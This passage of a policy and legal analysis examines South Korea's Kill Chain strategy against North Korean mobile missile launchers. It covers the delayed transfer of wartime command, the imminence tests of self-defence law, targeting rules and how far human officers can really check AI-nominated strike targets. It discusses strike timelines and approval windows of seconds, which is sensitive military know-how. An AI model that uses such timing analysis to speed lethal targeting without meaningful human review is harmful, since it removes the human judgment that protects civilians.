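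In September Seoul and Washington promised to speed up the transfer (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US vow to strengthen cooperation to accelerate wartime OPCON transition* (2026)), and in early October they agreed on a provisional structure for the future command, to be made final in the last stage (Bahk's *Seoul, Washington agree on provisional structure for post-transition CFC*). But there was more friction a week later, when Brunson said in Washington that "conditions have changed", citing North Korea's recent missile launches. Seoul's defence ministry answered that the transfer might never happen if the goalposts kept moving, according to The Korea Herald's *Pentagon reaffirms conditions-based OPCON transition to S. Korea amid debate over timing* (2026).

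South Korea's defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, still hoped to finish the middle stage of verification and agree a target year for the transfer by the end of 2026. Kim Byung-joo, a ruling-party lawmaker, wanted Seoul to declare that it would exercise wartime control on its own if Washington refused, but Kang preferred consultation (Bahk's *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec*). Two days later, on 28 October, Kang and the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, postponed the annual meeting, where ministers would make these decisions, to early 2027 (Bahk's *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*). Kang said Hegseth had called talk of strains in the alliance "fake news", but he would not confirm the 2028 target (Bahk's *Defense minister says Hegseth dismissed talk of alliance strains as 'fake news'*).

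In early December even the structure of the future command was in doubt. On the 2nd, The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026) cited sources saying the allies were informally discussing two separate commands, much like the 2007 plan. The same day, Brunson declined to say whether the US military considered the middle stage certified (The Korea Times' *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict*). On the 3rd, a senior official in Lee's office said reports that Seoul wanted to dissolve CFC were completely false and that the transfer was one, two or three years away, according to 세계일보. A day later, defence ministry officials told SBS that the agenda for the ministers' annual meeting was unsettled because the command structure was unsettled.

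Kang and Hegseth still planned to meet in Washington in December, probably after the G20 summit in Miami on the 14th and 15th. As of early December, those talks had not taken place and the Pentagon was not giving a target year.

### Would transfer speed up a strike?

One argument for transferring wartime operational control to South Korea is continuity. South Korea's Joint Chiefs are in charge in peacetime and the Combined Forces Command in wartime, and The Diplomat argues that this split can break the continuity of command just as a crisis escalates. President Lee also supports the transfer on grounds of sovereignty, and on 29 November he said South Korea was fully capable of defending itself (The Korea Times' *President reaffirms push to reclaim wartime OPCON from US* (2026)). A South Korean general would presumably know the South Korean units and their weapons better than an American who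 rotates through the post. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the general could also make some strategic decisions in war that South Korean officers cannot make now.

How much time this saves depends on the command structure. If a South Korean general took over CFC, control would still pass from the Joint Chiefs to CFC at the start of a war. Both would have South Korean leaders, which should make the handover smoother, but the staffs would still have to carry it out. With two parallel commands, the Joint Chiefs could keep control of the Hyunmoo batteries throughout. But the American drones and satellites that found the launcher would be under a separate commander, so every request for them would have to go from one national headquarters to the other.

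Sceptics worry mainly about readiness. The Heritage Foundation wanted the allies to improve their capabilities before addressing who commands. South Korea still relies on the United States for much of its surveillance, so a South Korean commander could have the authority to strike without the surveillance data needed to use it. Observers quoted by The Korea Times also think Washington is uneasy about American troops serving under an ally, which could lead it to keep more units and data outside the new command. According to a separate article in The Diplomat, the future command's performance will depend most on how well the two countries' command and intelligence networks connect.

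Work's *What Would OPCON Transfer Mean for the UN Command in Korea?* points out that United Nations Command will stay under American leadership after the transfer. At present, the same general weighs the armistice against preparations for war and can settle the matter himself. After the transfer, a South Korean commander might want to prepare a strike while an American commander tried to calm the crisis, and the two would have to consult each other.

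Transferring wartime command to a South Korean general would probably change little for a first strike in peacetime, because South Korea already controls its own forces then and its president could order the strike. The transfer would matter more in the first hours of a war, when many launchers are moving and Combined Forces Command has just taken over. Even then, a South Korean general who still had to wait for both governments to agree might be no faster than an American one.

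## When would the law allow a strike before launch?

A president who has the authority to order a strike may still have no legal right to order one. Many lawyers accept that a state can strike first to stop an imminent attack. On that view, South Korea could hit a launcher before it fired if there were good evidence that North Korea had decided to attack and that South Korea would lose its last useful chance to respond if it waited. A launcher on the road would not be enough evidence, and usually neither would a raised missile. Other lawyers would rule out any strike until the attack begins. A few think the allies need no new justification, because the Korean War never formally ended.

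### The wording of the Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, but the Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though this would take too long when a launcher is exposed for ten minutes. A state can also use force in self-defence under Article 51.

Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long argued over whether those words cover an attack that has not started. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, left the question open in 1986. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), a study for the London institute Chatham House, drew on the answers of British lawyers and scholars. It reported that the right to stop an imminent attack was widely, though not universally, accepted.

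The two camps may disagree less than it seems. Many lawyers who require an actual attack think one has begun once preparations are far advanced and the attacker has both the intention and the means. If a crew is thirty seconds from firing on Seoul, one lawyer might see an imminent attack and another an attack already under way, and both could approve the strike. Both would need to know what North Korea intended, which sensors rarely show.

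Both camps would reject a preventive strike against a more distant threat. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) places pre-emptive and preventive strikes on one scale according to how much the defender knows. At the end closest to an actual attack, the state has to be virtually certain who will attack, when and where, but it needs no such certainty at the preventive end.

### Four tests of imminence

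The oldest test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried weapons for Canadian rebels. In 1837 British forces entered US territory, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing an American, as Davila, Shadle and Winright recount in *A Pre-Emptive First Strike Against North Korea?* Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no moment for deliberation. The force used also could not exceed what that necessity required.

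Webster's formula, taken literally, fits Kill Chain badly, because the South Korean military has spent years planning and sets aside minutes for the decision. Lawyers generally take the formula to mean that the danger leaves no time for anything except force.

Under the Chatham House Principles of 2005, an attack is imminent when any further delay would leave the victim unable to defend itself effectively. A government can consider how grave the attack would be, whether it would come without warning, and what the attacker has done before. An adversary's nuclear weapons therefore count towards imminence, but possessing them does not alone create a right to strike. The adversary must also intend to attack, and the defender must assess the evidence in good faith.

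Daniel Bethlehem, one of the lawyers who answered the Chatham House questionnaire, published his own principles in 2012, after serving as chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. He wrote them for attacks by armed groups and listed five factors:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
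- the likely scale of the harm
- whether a later chance to act might cause less harm to bystanders

In December 2016 the Obama administration applied the same factors to self-defence against states, according to Duke University's *Assessing the legal case for the use of force against North Korea* (2017). It added that a government need not know exactly where an attack will land if it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* describes a dispute over a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, thought Egan's position was almost the same as the Bush administration's doctrine of preemption, while Bethlehem saw a big difference.

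The last test is the "last feasible window". Just Security's *Best Advice for Policymakers on "Bloody Nose" Strike against North Korea* takes it from a 2004 article by one of its two authors. Under this test, a state may strike first if it must act immediately to defend itself meaningfully and the attacker is irrevocably committed to attacking. People who cite the test often drop the second condition. Without it, a government could claim it had one last chance to strike whenever an enemy was about to move a weapon underground.

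### Applying the tests to a launcher

No court has applied these tests to a mobile launcher, so the table gives only a likely reading of each. It assumes the allies have no other evidence of North Korea's intentions.

| What the allies see | *Caroline* | Chatham House | Bethlehem | Last feasible window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher leaves its shelter | No | No | No in calm times, weak in a crisis | No |
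| The crew raises a missile | No | Doubtful | Arguable in a severe crisis | No, without proof of commitment |
| The crew raises a missile during a declared test | No | No | No | No |
| A salvo is flying towards South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Leaving the shelter* is routine because crews drive out to train. In the earlier worked example, about 2 percent of alarms raised by launcher deployments in calm times were correct.

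*A raised missile* looks much more threatening, but the commander may have to decide before seeing one. Suppose a crew raises its missile eight minutes after leaving the shelter and fires at minute ten, and an allied missile needs four minutes to arrive. The commander has to give the order by minute six, two minutes before the crew raises the missile. A lawful strike would then have to rest on something the allies learned earlier, such as an intercepted order or an attack elsewhere. Bethlehem's factors help the defender most here, because a nuclear warhead makes the likely harm so large. Even so, under the standard in the Just Security article, the allies would need reliable intelligence that North Korea has decided to attack and that nothing short of force will stop it.

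*A declared test* is less likely to be an attack, though North Korea could use a false announcement as cover. If the allies had strong evidence of an attack, the announcement would not protect the launcher. A test alone gives them no right to strike. Two US Army officers, Shane Reeves and Rob Lawless, argued in 2018 that an unarmed missile landing in Japan's territorial sea could count as an armed attack. A Just Security article called this unsupportable unless North Korea fired the missile knowing that it would land where people lived. The article also noted that the ICJ counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, whereas the United States counts any. Wilmshurst supports the lower threshold.

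*A salvo already fired* at South Korea settles the argument about Article 51, even for launchers that have not fired yet. According to Wilmshurst, even some lawyers who deny any right to strike first accept that a completed attack allows a state to act against the next one. The allies could therefore strike other crews preparing to fire if they expected more attacks. A pause between the salvo and the response would not necessarily end that right. The *Inherent Right of Self-Defense Through the Lens of the 2010 Cheonan Attack* treats delay as only one factor in judging necessity, and concludes that South Korea had a right of self-defence after a torpedo sank its warship *Cheonan*. The allies would have to report their action to the Security Council immediately.

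If Seoul opposed a strike, Washington could not justify it as defense of South Korea, because the ICJ has ruled that a state can defend another only if the victim asks for help. Washington would have to show that an attack on Americans was imminent. That might be possible, because an attack on a country's armed forces abroad counts as an attack on the country, and a missile aimed at the US base at Camp Humphreys would qualify.

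### Bolton's case for striking first

At the end of February 2018, John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, published an article in The Wall Street Journal making a legal case for attacking North Korea. Within weeks, President Trump chose him as national security adviser. The Gatestone Institute, which Bolton chaired when the article came out, reprinted it.

Bolton argued that the threat was already imminent, because the CIA's director had said North Korea was months away from being able to deliver nuclear warheads to the United States. He thought Webster's test was outdated because it came from the age of steam, when an enemy took far longer to arrive. He added that American intelligence on North Korea had gaps, so a president who waited until the last minute might act only after the North had working weapons.

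He compared imminence with territorial waters, which states once limited to three nautical miles because that was as far as a cannonball could fly. Presidents Roosevelt and Reagan later extended American claims as threats changed. He also cited Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 as evidence that practice had changed.

Most replies focused on the difference between preemption and prevention. The American Conservative objected that North Korea was not preparing an attack, so Bolton was defending a preventive war and calling it preemptive. Van Jackson argued in War on the Rocks (2018) that imminence matters strategically as well as legally. He expected North Korea to retaliate after every preventive strike, but thought a truly preemptive one might, in some circumstances, avoid retaliation. The Intercept (2018) found it odd that Bolton in particular would invoke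 international law. Sagan and Weiner (2018) called the plan illegal in *Bolton's Illegal War Plan for North Korea*.

Bolton was right that missiles shorten the time for a decision, and the Chatham House Principles already allow for this. But he used the point to drop the requirement that an adversary intend to attack. Gaps in intelligence make waiting riskier, and they also make it harder to know whether an attack is coming. His comparison with territorial waters is also weak. A UN treaty already allowed states to claim twelve miles when Reagan did so in 1988, but no treaty allows them to bomb a country for building weapons.

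*North Korea and the Law on Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a post reprinted by Dipublico, offers a more serious version of Bolton's view. It argues that waiting for a hostile state to make its nuclear threat operational could leave the victim with no meaningful defence. It also notes that most states stayed silent after Israel's 2007 attack in Syria, though few have endorsed the wider reading of self-defence. Silence is hard to interpret, since a government may accept the legal argument or dislike the country under attack. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Iraq's reactor.

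Bolton and his critics disagreed about destroying a weapons programme, not about striking a crew that was about to fire. The critics could therefore reject Bolton's proposal and still accept a Kill Chain strike on good evidence.

### Did the Korean War ever end?

If the Korean War never ended, the allies might not need to prove imminence. In 2009 the lawyer Gordon Chang argued that North Korea had ended the 1953 armistice by repeatedly renouncing it, so the United States was free to use force. Francis Boyle, another American lawyer, made a similar argument after North Korea renounced the armistice again in 2013. He relied on the US Army's field manual, under which a party to an open-ended armistice can resume fighting after giving notice, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Korea Armistice "Dead"*.

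The argument has some official support. The Pentagon's 2016 law of war manual takes the traditional view that an armistice suspends a war without ending it, and cites Korea as an example of a long-lasting armistice. In 2014 the International Criminal Court prosecutor's office described the two Koreas as technically still at war when it examined the sinking of the *Cheonan*. But it was deciding whether the sinking was a war crime, which is a separate question from whether either side had the right to attack.

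The text of the armistice supports the opposite view. Under paragraph 62, it stays in force until both sides replace it with a political settlement, according to Norton's *Ending the Korean Armistice Agreement* (1997). Dipublico's *Are the two Koreas Now at War?* notes that most South Korean scholars conclude from the armistice's terms that North Korea cannot end it alone. Tokola quotes a 1996 Security Council statement, which both China and the United States endorsed, that the armistice remains in force. 38 North's *Peace with Pyongyang* (2018) describes the armistice as only a weak safeguard, since a serious violation by one side gives the other a right to denounce it and eventually resume fighting.

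A deeper objection is based on the UN Charter. Dapo Akande, an Oxford law professor, argues that the Charter removed the old right to resume a war by giving notice. Seunghyun Sally Nam describes Korea as between war and peace but still concludes that either side may use force only in self-defence under Article 51. Angela Semee Kim likewise starts from the rule that any use of force needs a justification under the Charter.

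The Security Council set a precedent in 1951 when it told Egypt that, after two and a half years of armistice with Israel, neither side could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent. The Korean armistice has lasted more than 73 years. Seoul has also acted as though it needed a new justification for using force. After the *Cheonan* sank, President Lee Myung-bak warned that the South would exercise its right of self-defence if the North violated its territory again.

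Duke University's analysis finds another possible legal basis in the 1950 Security Council resolutions, which recommended helping South Korea and were never withdrawn. According to 38 North, however, the allied forces had arguably completed that task by September 1950, when they pushed the invaders back across the 38th parallel.

The armistice argument would also help North Korea. If the allies could strike any launcher because the war has not ended, North Korean crews could fire on Seoul on the same grounds.

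### Constitutions and official statements

Article 5 of South Korea's constitution renounces aggressive war and gives the armed forces the task of national defence. It permits a defensive strike but doesn't define one. Article 6 gives generally recognised international law the force of domestic law, so a South Korean court would probably face the same questions about imminence. It would be hard to defend a strike on the North as an internal matter under Article 3, which claims the whole peninsula as South Korean territory, because the two Koreas have been separate UN members since 1991.

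General Jung Seung-jo, then chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs, told parliament in February 2013 that the South would strike first if the North clearly intended to use a nuclear weapon, and called this a right of self-defence. The defence ministry's condition for a strike is clear signs that North Korea is about to use its missiles. Both conditions include intent, so they come close to the Chatham House test.

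A looser version leaves out intent. Jeong (2024), in *The Necessity of Preemptive Kill Chain Operations Using the F-35*, reports that Yoon Suk-yeol argued as a presidential candidate in 2022 that a preemptive strike would preserve peace, and takes this to mean that signs of a nuclear missile leave no choice but to strike. Jeong, a lieutenant-colonel who wrote the paper as a student at the Canadian Forces College, would attack only targets directly tied to the nuclear threat and use as few weapons as possible. Those limits fit the law's demand for proportionate force, but his examples of good preemption, the 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, are poor legal precedents. The Security Council condemned the attack on the reactor, and Washington did not rely on self-defence for the invasion.

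The United States and Britain have not been much clearer. In a study, Chris O'Meara of the University of Exeter urges both countries and Australia to explain how they would respond to an imminent attack, according to Scottish Legal News' *Urgent need for UK and allies to clarify response*.

Japan's stated policy sets a later threshold. Its December 2022 security strategy introduced "counterstrike" missiles that can hit launch sites in another country. Japan would use them only after an armed attack, when it had no other means of stopping further missiles, and with the minimum force necessary. The strategy rules out striking before an attack has occurred.

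The Japanese government has never said it must wait for a missile to land. In 2003 Shigeru Ishiba, then defence chief and later prime minister, told parliament that if North Korea announced it would turn Tokyo into a sea of fire and began fuelling its missiles, Japan could regard the attack as started. Solid-fuel missiles need no fuelling before launch, so they would not give that sign. Since 2015, Japanese law has also allowed force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's own survival. That might cover a war in Korea, but probably not a strike before anyone has fired.

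### What the attacks on Iran changed

Israel called its attack on Iran in June 2025 preemptive and said it had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Japan's foreign minister condemned the attack on the day it began. Three days later, Japan joined the rest of the G7 in affirming Israel's right to defend itself. The United States told the Security Council that its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites were collective self-defence with Israel.

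Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, judged from the public evidence that the Israeli attack was almost certainly illegal, because Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon and did not appear to have decided to use one. The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany suggested that the attack could be a new stage in a war already under way, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile fire in 2024. This resembles the armistice argument in Korea, except that the earlier fighting was months old rather than decades old.

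The joint US-Israeli attack of February 2026 came eight months after the previous war stopped, so a lawyer defending it would need either to argue that the earlier war had continued through the ceasefire or to show that a new attack was imminent. Under the last-window test, Iran's effort to rebuild its missile force would not be enough on its own to show imminence.

The two wars gave little legal guidance on Kill Chain. The Israeli military claimed that its aircraft hit launch sites minutes before crews were due to fire, but the two countries were already fighting, so each strike didn't have to be justified by the crews' intentions. The G7's response suggests that a government with powerful allies can strike early without much diplomatic backlash. If more states come to treat early strikes as lawful, the standard will loosen for North Korea's allies as well.

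### Hitting the right vehicle

The law of armed conflict governs how the allies carry out a strike, whether or not they had the right to strike. Its main treaty here is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Both Koreas have joined it, and the United States has not but accepts many of the same duties.

Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. A launcher is a military target even during an exercise, so whether a launch is a test affects the right to start a war but does not protect the launcher once a war has begun. Confirming that a vehicle is a launcher is difficult. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify this, and in practice states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible given the circumstances, including military ones.

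The law may therefore require less checking when a launcher is exposed only briefly, but commanders cannot skip a check they have time for. In the earlier example, a second independent sensor raised the chance that a marked object was a launcher from 8 to 89 percent. If a drone is already overhead and can look again in twenty seconds, the commander should wait for it. If the only other sensor is a satellite due in half an hour, waiting is probably not feasible, but that alone does not make an 8 percent chance enough to justify firing.

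If an attacker is unsure whether an object normally used by civilians has a military use, the Protocol also requires the attacker to presume that it does not. This rule probably covers an ordinary lorry. The US manual has required a similar presumption since a 2023 revision. Neither rule sets a percentage for how certain the attacker must be, and lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded with the same information.

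The choice of weapon matters for the same reason. The attacker must call off a strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military. A pilot can turn away if the target proves to be a bus, but a crew that has fired a ballistic missile probably can't call it back. A jet may therefore be the better choice legally when the identification is weak, and a missile when the identification is strong and time is short.

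Even against a confirmed launcher, commanders must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Stopping a missile aimed at Seoul would be a very large advantage, so this rule would forbid fewer strikes than usual. North Korea must also keep launchers away from civilians where it can, but if it parked one beside a school, the allies would still have to follow this rule.

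### Does an honest mistake excuse anyone?

A mistaken belief that North Korea was about to launch would probably not entirely excuse the state. When the ICJ ruled in 2003 on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it treated necessity as a strict and objective test that left the attacker no discretion. Under that test, if North Korea was only holding an exercise, the South Korean strike was unlawful even if the president sincerely believed otherwise. Wilmshurst accepts the strict rule but observes that governments can only judge in good faith on the facts available at the time. The UN's International Law Commission does not include mistake of fact among the circumstances that excuse a state, such as consent and force majeure. Even where an excuse applies, a state may still owe compensation.

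A mistake also has to be reasonable before anyone is likely to excuse it. Even in the earlier crisis example, about one alarm in three was false, so an alarm was far from giving the near-certainty that the stricter tests require.

Individual officers have more protection. The International Criminal Court can try people for war crimes committed on South Korean territory or by South Korean nationals, but prosecutors must generally prove intent and knowledge. A battery commander who honestly mistook a bus for a launcher would lack that intent. The law on recklessness is less settled, because the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. An officer who ignored an available drone picture could therefore be at greater legal risk than one who had none.

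The same strike can also have different legal consequences for the state and the commander. If the allies mistake an exercise for an attack and destroy a real launcher, the government may have broken the Charter while the crew that fired obeyed the law of armed conflict. The crime of aggression applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action, so it might apply to a president but not the battery commander.

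### Software as evidence

The law of self-defence doesn't appear to prevent a government from relying on software. The Chatham House Principles accept that some evidence comes from interpreting many small pieces of information, as an AI system would do with satellite images, radio signals and drone video. But the grounds for a strike must be open to objective assessment, and a government should publish them where it reasonably can. A score of 95 percent doesn't meet that standard unless someone can explain how the system produced it.

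An outside lawyer would want to see the images behind the score, the software's error rates on harmless launches, and the prior probability, which an intelligence officer entered before the alarm. The prior could decide the case, since changing it alone lowered the result in the earlier example from 68 percent to 16.

Developers can test whether the software recognises a launcher by using photographs of launchers, so a court could check that part of a government's claim. Because they cannot run a similar test for a North Korean decision to attack, a careful government would use the software only to show that a launcher was there and had raised its missile. It would rely on other intelligence, such as an intercepted order, to show what Kim Jong Un had decided.

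The record could also hurt the government that kept it, because it would include which warnings staff dismissed, how long an officer looked at the image, and whether the system had mistakenly flagged the same valley the week before. Deleting the record would make it harder to prove good faith, so South Korea would need to decide before a crisis what to store and who may see it.

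## How much human deliberation survives?

A commander facing one launcher, in a crisis that leaders have already thought through, has time to look at the evidence and refuse to strike, but one facing ten at once can do little more than glance at each picture. Before that happens, leaders need to have decided what would count as an attack and what risks they would accept by striking first. Software can leave more time for judgement, but a launcher hunt creates pressure to use that time to hit more targets or strike earlier.

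### Eighteen seconds

In the timetable that Hong reported, soldiers have three minutes to choose a weapon and decide whether to attack. If software chooses the weapons, the commander can spend all three minutes deciding. If ten targets are nominated at once, that leaves an average of 18 seconds for each.

Three officers working side by side would have 54 seconds per launcher. But each would see only part of the situation, and someone would still have to judge whether ten launchers on the road at once mean a war or an exercise.

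A sound approval has to settle four questions.

| Question | What would answer it | Does it fit in 18 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a launcher? | A clear image and a second sensor that agrees | Yes, if both are already on the screen |
| Is it about to fire? | A raised missile, and evidence that North Korea has decided to attack | Only the first part |
| Who is nearby? | A fresh image, a map of buildings, and an estimate of who will be there on impact | Partly |
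| What may follow? | A judgement about retaliation, the other launchers and the ally's view | No |

The third question is harder than it looks because the image only shows who is near the launcher now. A ballistic missile fired from 300 kilometres away takes five minutes to land, and in that time a bus driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres. An officer would have to check the road in both directions, which is difficult in a few seconds.

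Studying the picture longer won't answer the fourth question, which concerns retaliation. A president can think about it for days before a crisis and for hours during one. If nobody has done so, the officer with 18 seconds to decide answers it by default, because approving the strike means accepting whatever follows.

### Approving, stopping and setting the rules

A person can control a strike in three ways. The system may need an officer's approval for each strike, it may go ahead unless a supervisor stops it, or it may act within rules a commander has set beforehand, such as the area, the hours and the type of target. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

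The difference shows when the officer runs out of time. Suppose ten nominations arrive and the officer has time to examine only four, all of them launchers. If each strike needs the officer's approval, the allies fire at those four and leave the other six alone. If the officer can only stop strikes, the allies fire at all ten, including the six that nobody checked. If strikes follow rules set beforehand, the allies also fire at all ten, and nobody is required to examine any of them.

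A supervisor's right to stop a strike is also less useful with a ballistic missile than with a jet or a circling drone, because the supervisor probably loses it when the battery fires.

A system that requires an officer to approve each nomination can become one that the officer only supervises, without any change in the software. This happens when the officer has no time to do anything but approve, and so in practice never intervenes.

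The South Korean Army already wants people to supervise more and operate less. The Korea Times quoted its policy chief, Major General Lee Kyung-jin, as saying at the October drill in Yangpyeong, "If you want to operate 10 drones, you need 10 people." He wants one person to run several. The chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, called this a move from "one-to-one control to one-to-many supervision". Both were talking about drones and robots, and a commander still made the decision to fire in the drill. But a person supervising ten drones would also receive everything they find.

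### What the US directive requires

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

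The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find the targets, identify them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. A launcher strike in which AI does everything up to the officer's click is therefore semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon does not require a special senior review for it.

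A drone that an officer sends into a valley to attack any KN-23 launcher it finds would instead be an autonomous weapon. The directive says that a particular model of tank or aircraft is too general to count as a specific group of targets, and the same reasoning applies to a model of launcher. Three senior officials would have to approve the drone before formal development and again before use. It would also have to stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it could not, break off or ask for further instructions.

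The directive probably doesn't cover decision support by itself, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Software like Maven recommends a target, and a separate crew fires. A lawyer could argue that the directive does cover it, because it uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes equipment related to the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require changing the definition.

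The omission matters because the directive's rules for interfaces and data suit decision support well. They require two things that an officer with 18 seconds needs: an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that they can audit and have explained to them.

Weaker principles do apply to decision support. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six "responsible AI" tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, stressed that the memo is not a department instruction. Her team surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according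 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

The contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic centered on a similar distinction. Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The US military is not publicly known to use any frontier model that way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But Anthropic's refusal doesn't cover data analysis, for which the military reportedly used the company's model Claude in the war with Iran.

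### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It keeps commanders accountable but doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

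Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued its revised autonomous weapons policy. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the existing policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Congress may set more specific rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to let operators supervise and intervene, give them enough data to monitor the systems, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. For an allied strike, the record of target selection would probably be the most useful part, because investigators could see what the officer saw. The draft also bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but that ban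 would not affect a conventional strike on a launcher, even if the launcher carried a nuclear missile.

The bill was still unfinished in mid-November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain after the Democrats' election win. In the previous year's defence act, Congress enacted a narrower provision requiring notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). That provision concerns weapons, so it probably adds nothing on decision support.

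### What South Korea requires

South Korea does not appear to have published anything as detailed as the US directive. Its general AI law, the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence, took effect in January 2026 but exempts AI used only for defence or national security. According to Choi, the government planned a separate defence AI law and hoped to pass it by the middle of 2026. In September the defence ministry was still promoting such a law at the forum Oh reported on.

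In January the ministry created a senior post to oversee AI and a bureau for AI policy and data. These may produce rules in time, but creating them does not set how long a battalion commander should spend looking at a picture.

South Korea hosted the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, which produced a non-binding *Blueprint for Action*. The blueprint covers military AI generally, including decision support. It calls for appropriate human involvement and says that responsibility can't pass to machines. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Such wording would allow either a ten-minute review or an 18-second one.

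South Korea's practice is clearer than its written policy, since a commander gave the order at Yangpyeong. But nobody has said publicly that the law requires this, or that the allies would keep the same procedure against ten launchers.

Choi wants Seoul and Washington to agree on joint safeguards for AI in Combined Forces Command. Without them, an American officer bound by the directive could be working on the same target as a South Korean officer bound by no equivalent rule.

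### Do people check the machine?

Human approval adds safety only if the person sometimes says no. Two 2024 experiments tested this in military settings, with somewhat different results.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or civilians, identified one of them, and chose whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

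In the earlier example, detection software wrongly marked 100 vehicles in a day. Suppose an analyst working alone would reject 90 of them. If the analyst deferred to the software in 60 percent of disagreements, they would reject only 36, and 64 vehicles would go forward instead of 10.

This is probably too pessimistic for trained staff. The participants were students and online volunteers who saw the images only briefly, and no lives were at stake. They also could not learn that the robot was guessing, whereas soldiers who worked with Maven for months did notice when bad weather made an algorithm worse. Still, an officer who has 18 seconds and has never seen the software fail is more like the participants.

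*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI, and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This gives some support to training staff about AI, but a short course might be worse than none if it only moves them from distrust to overreliance. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to officers whose job is to identify targets.

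Neither experiment reproduced the hardest part of a launcher hunt, which is that refusing to strike a real launcher could lead to thousands of deaths. Fear of that outcome would push officers towards approval even if they did not especially trust the software.

### Approval times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for how long people spend approving AI-generated targets comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for a +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli AI system. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

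The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called its software a tool for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. It did not publish its own approval times, which would have been the most direct answer. The 20-second figure is a serious allegation, but the officers were anonymous and outsiders can't check their accounts. It also concerns only part of one campaign, so it is not an average for the war.

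The comparison with Korea is also limited because a launcher is often visible in a picture, while membership in an armed group usually isn't. Twenty seconds might therefore be enough to confirm a launcher in a clear image but far too little to confirm a militant.

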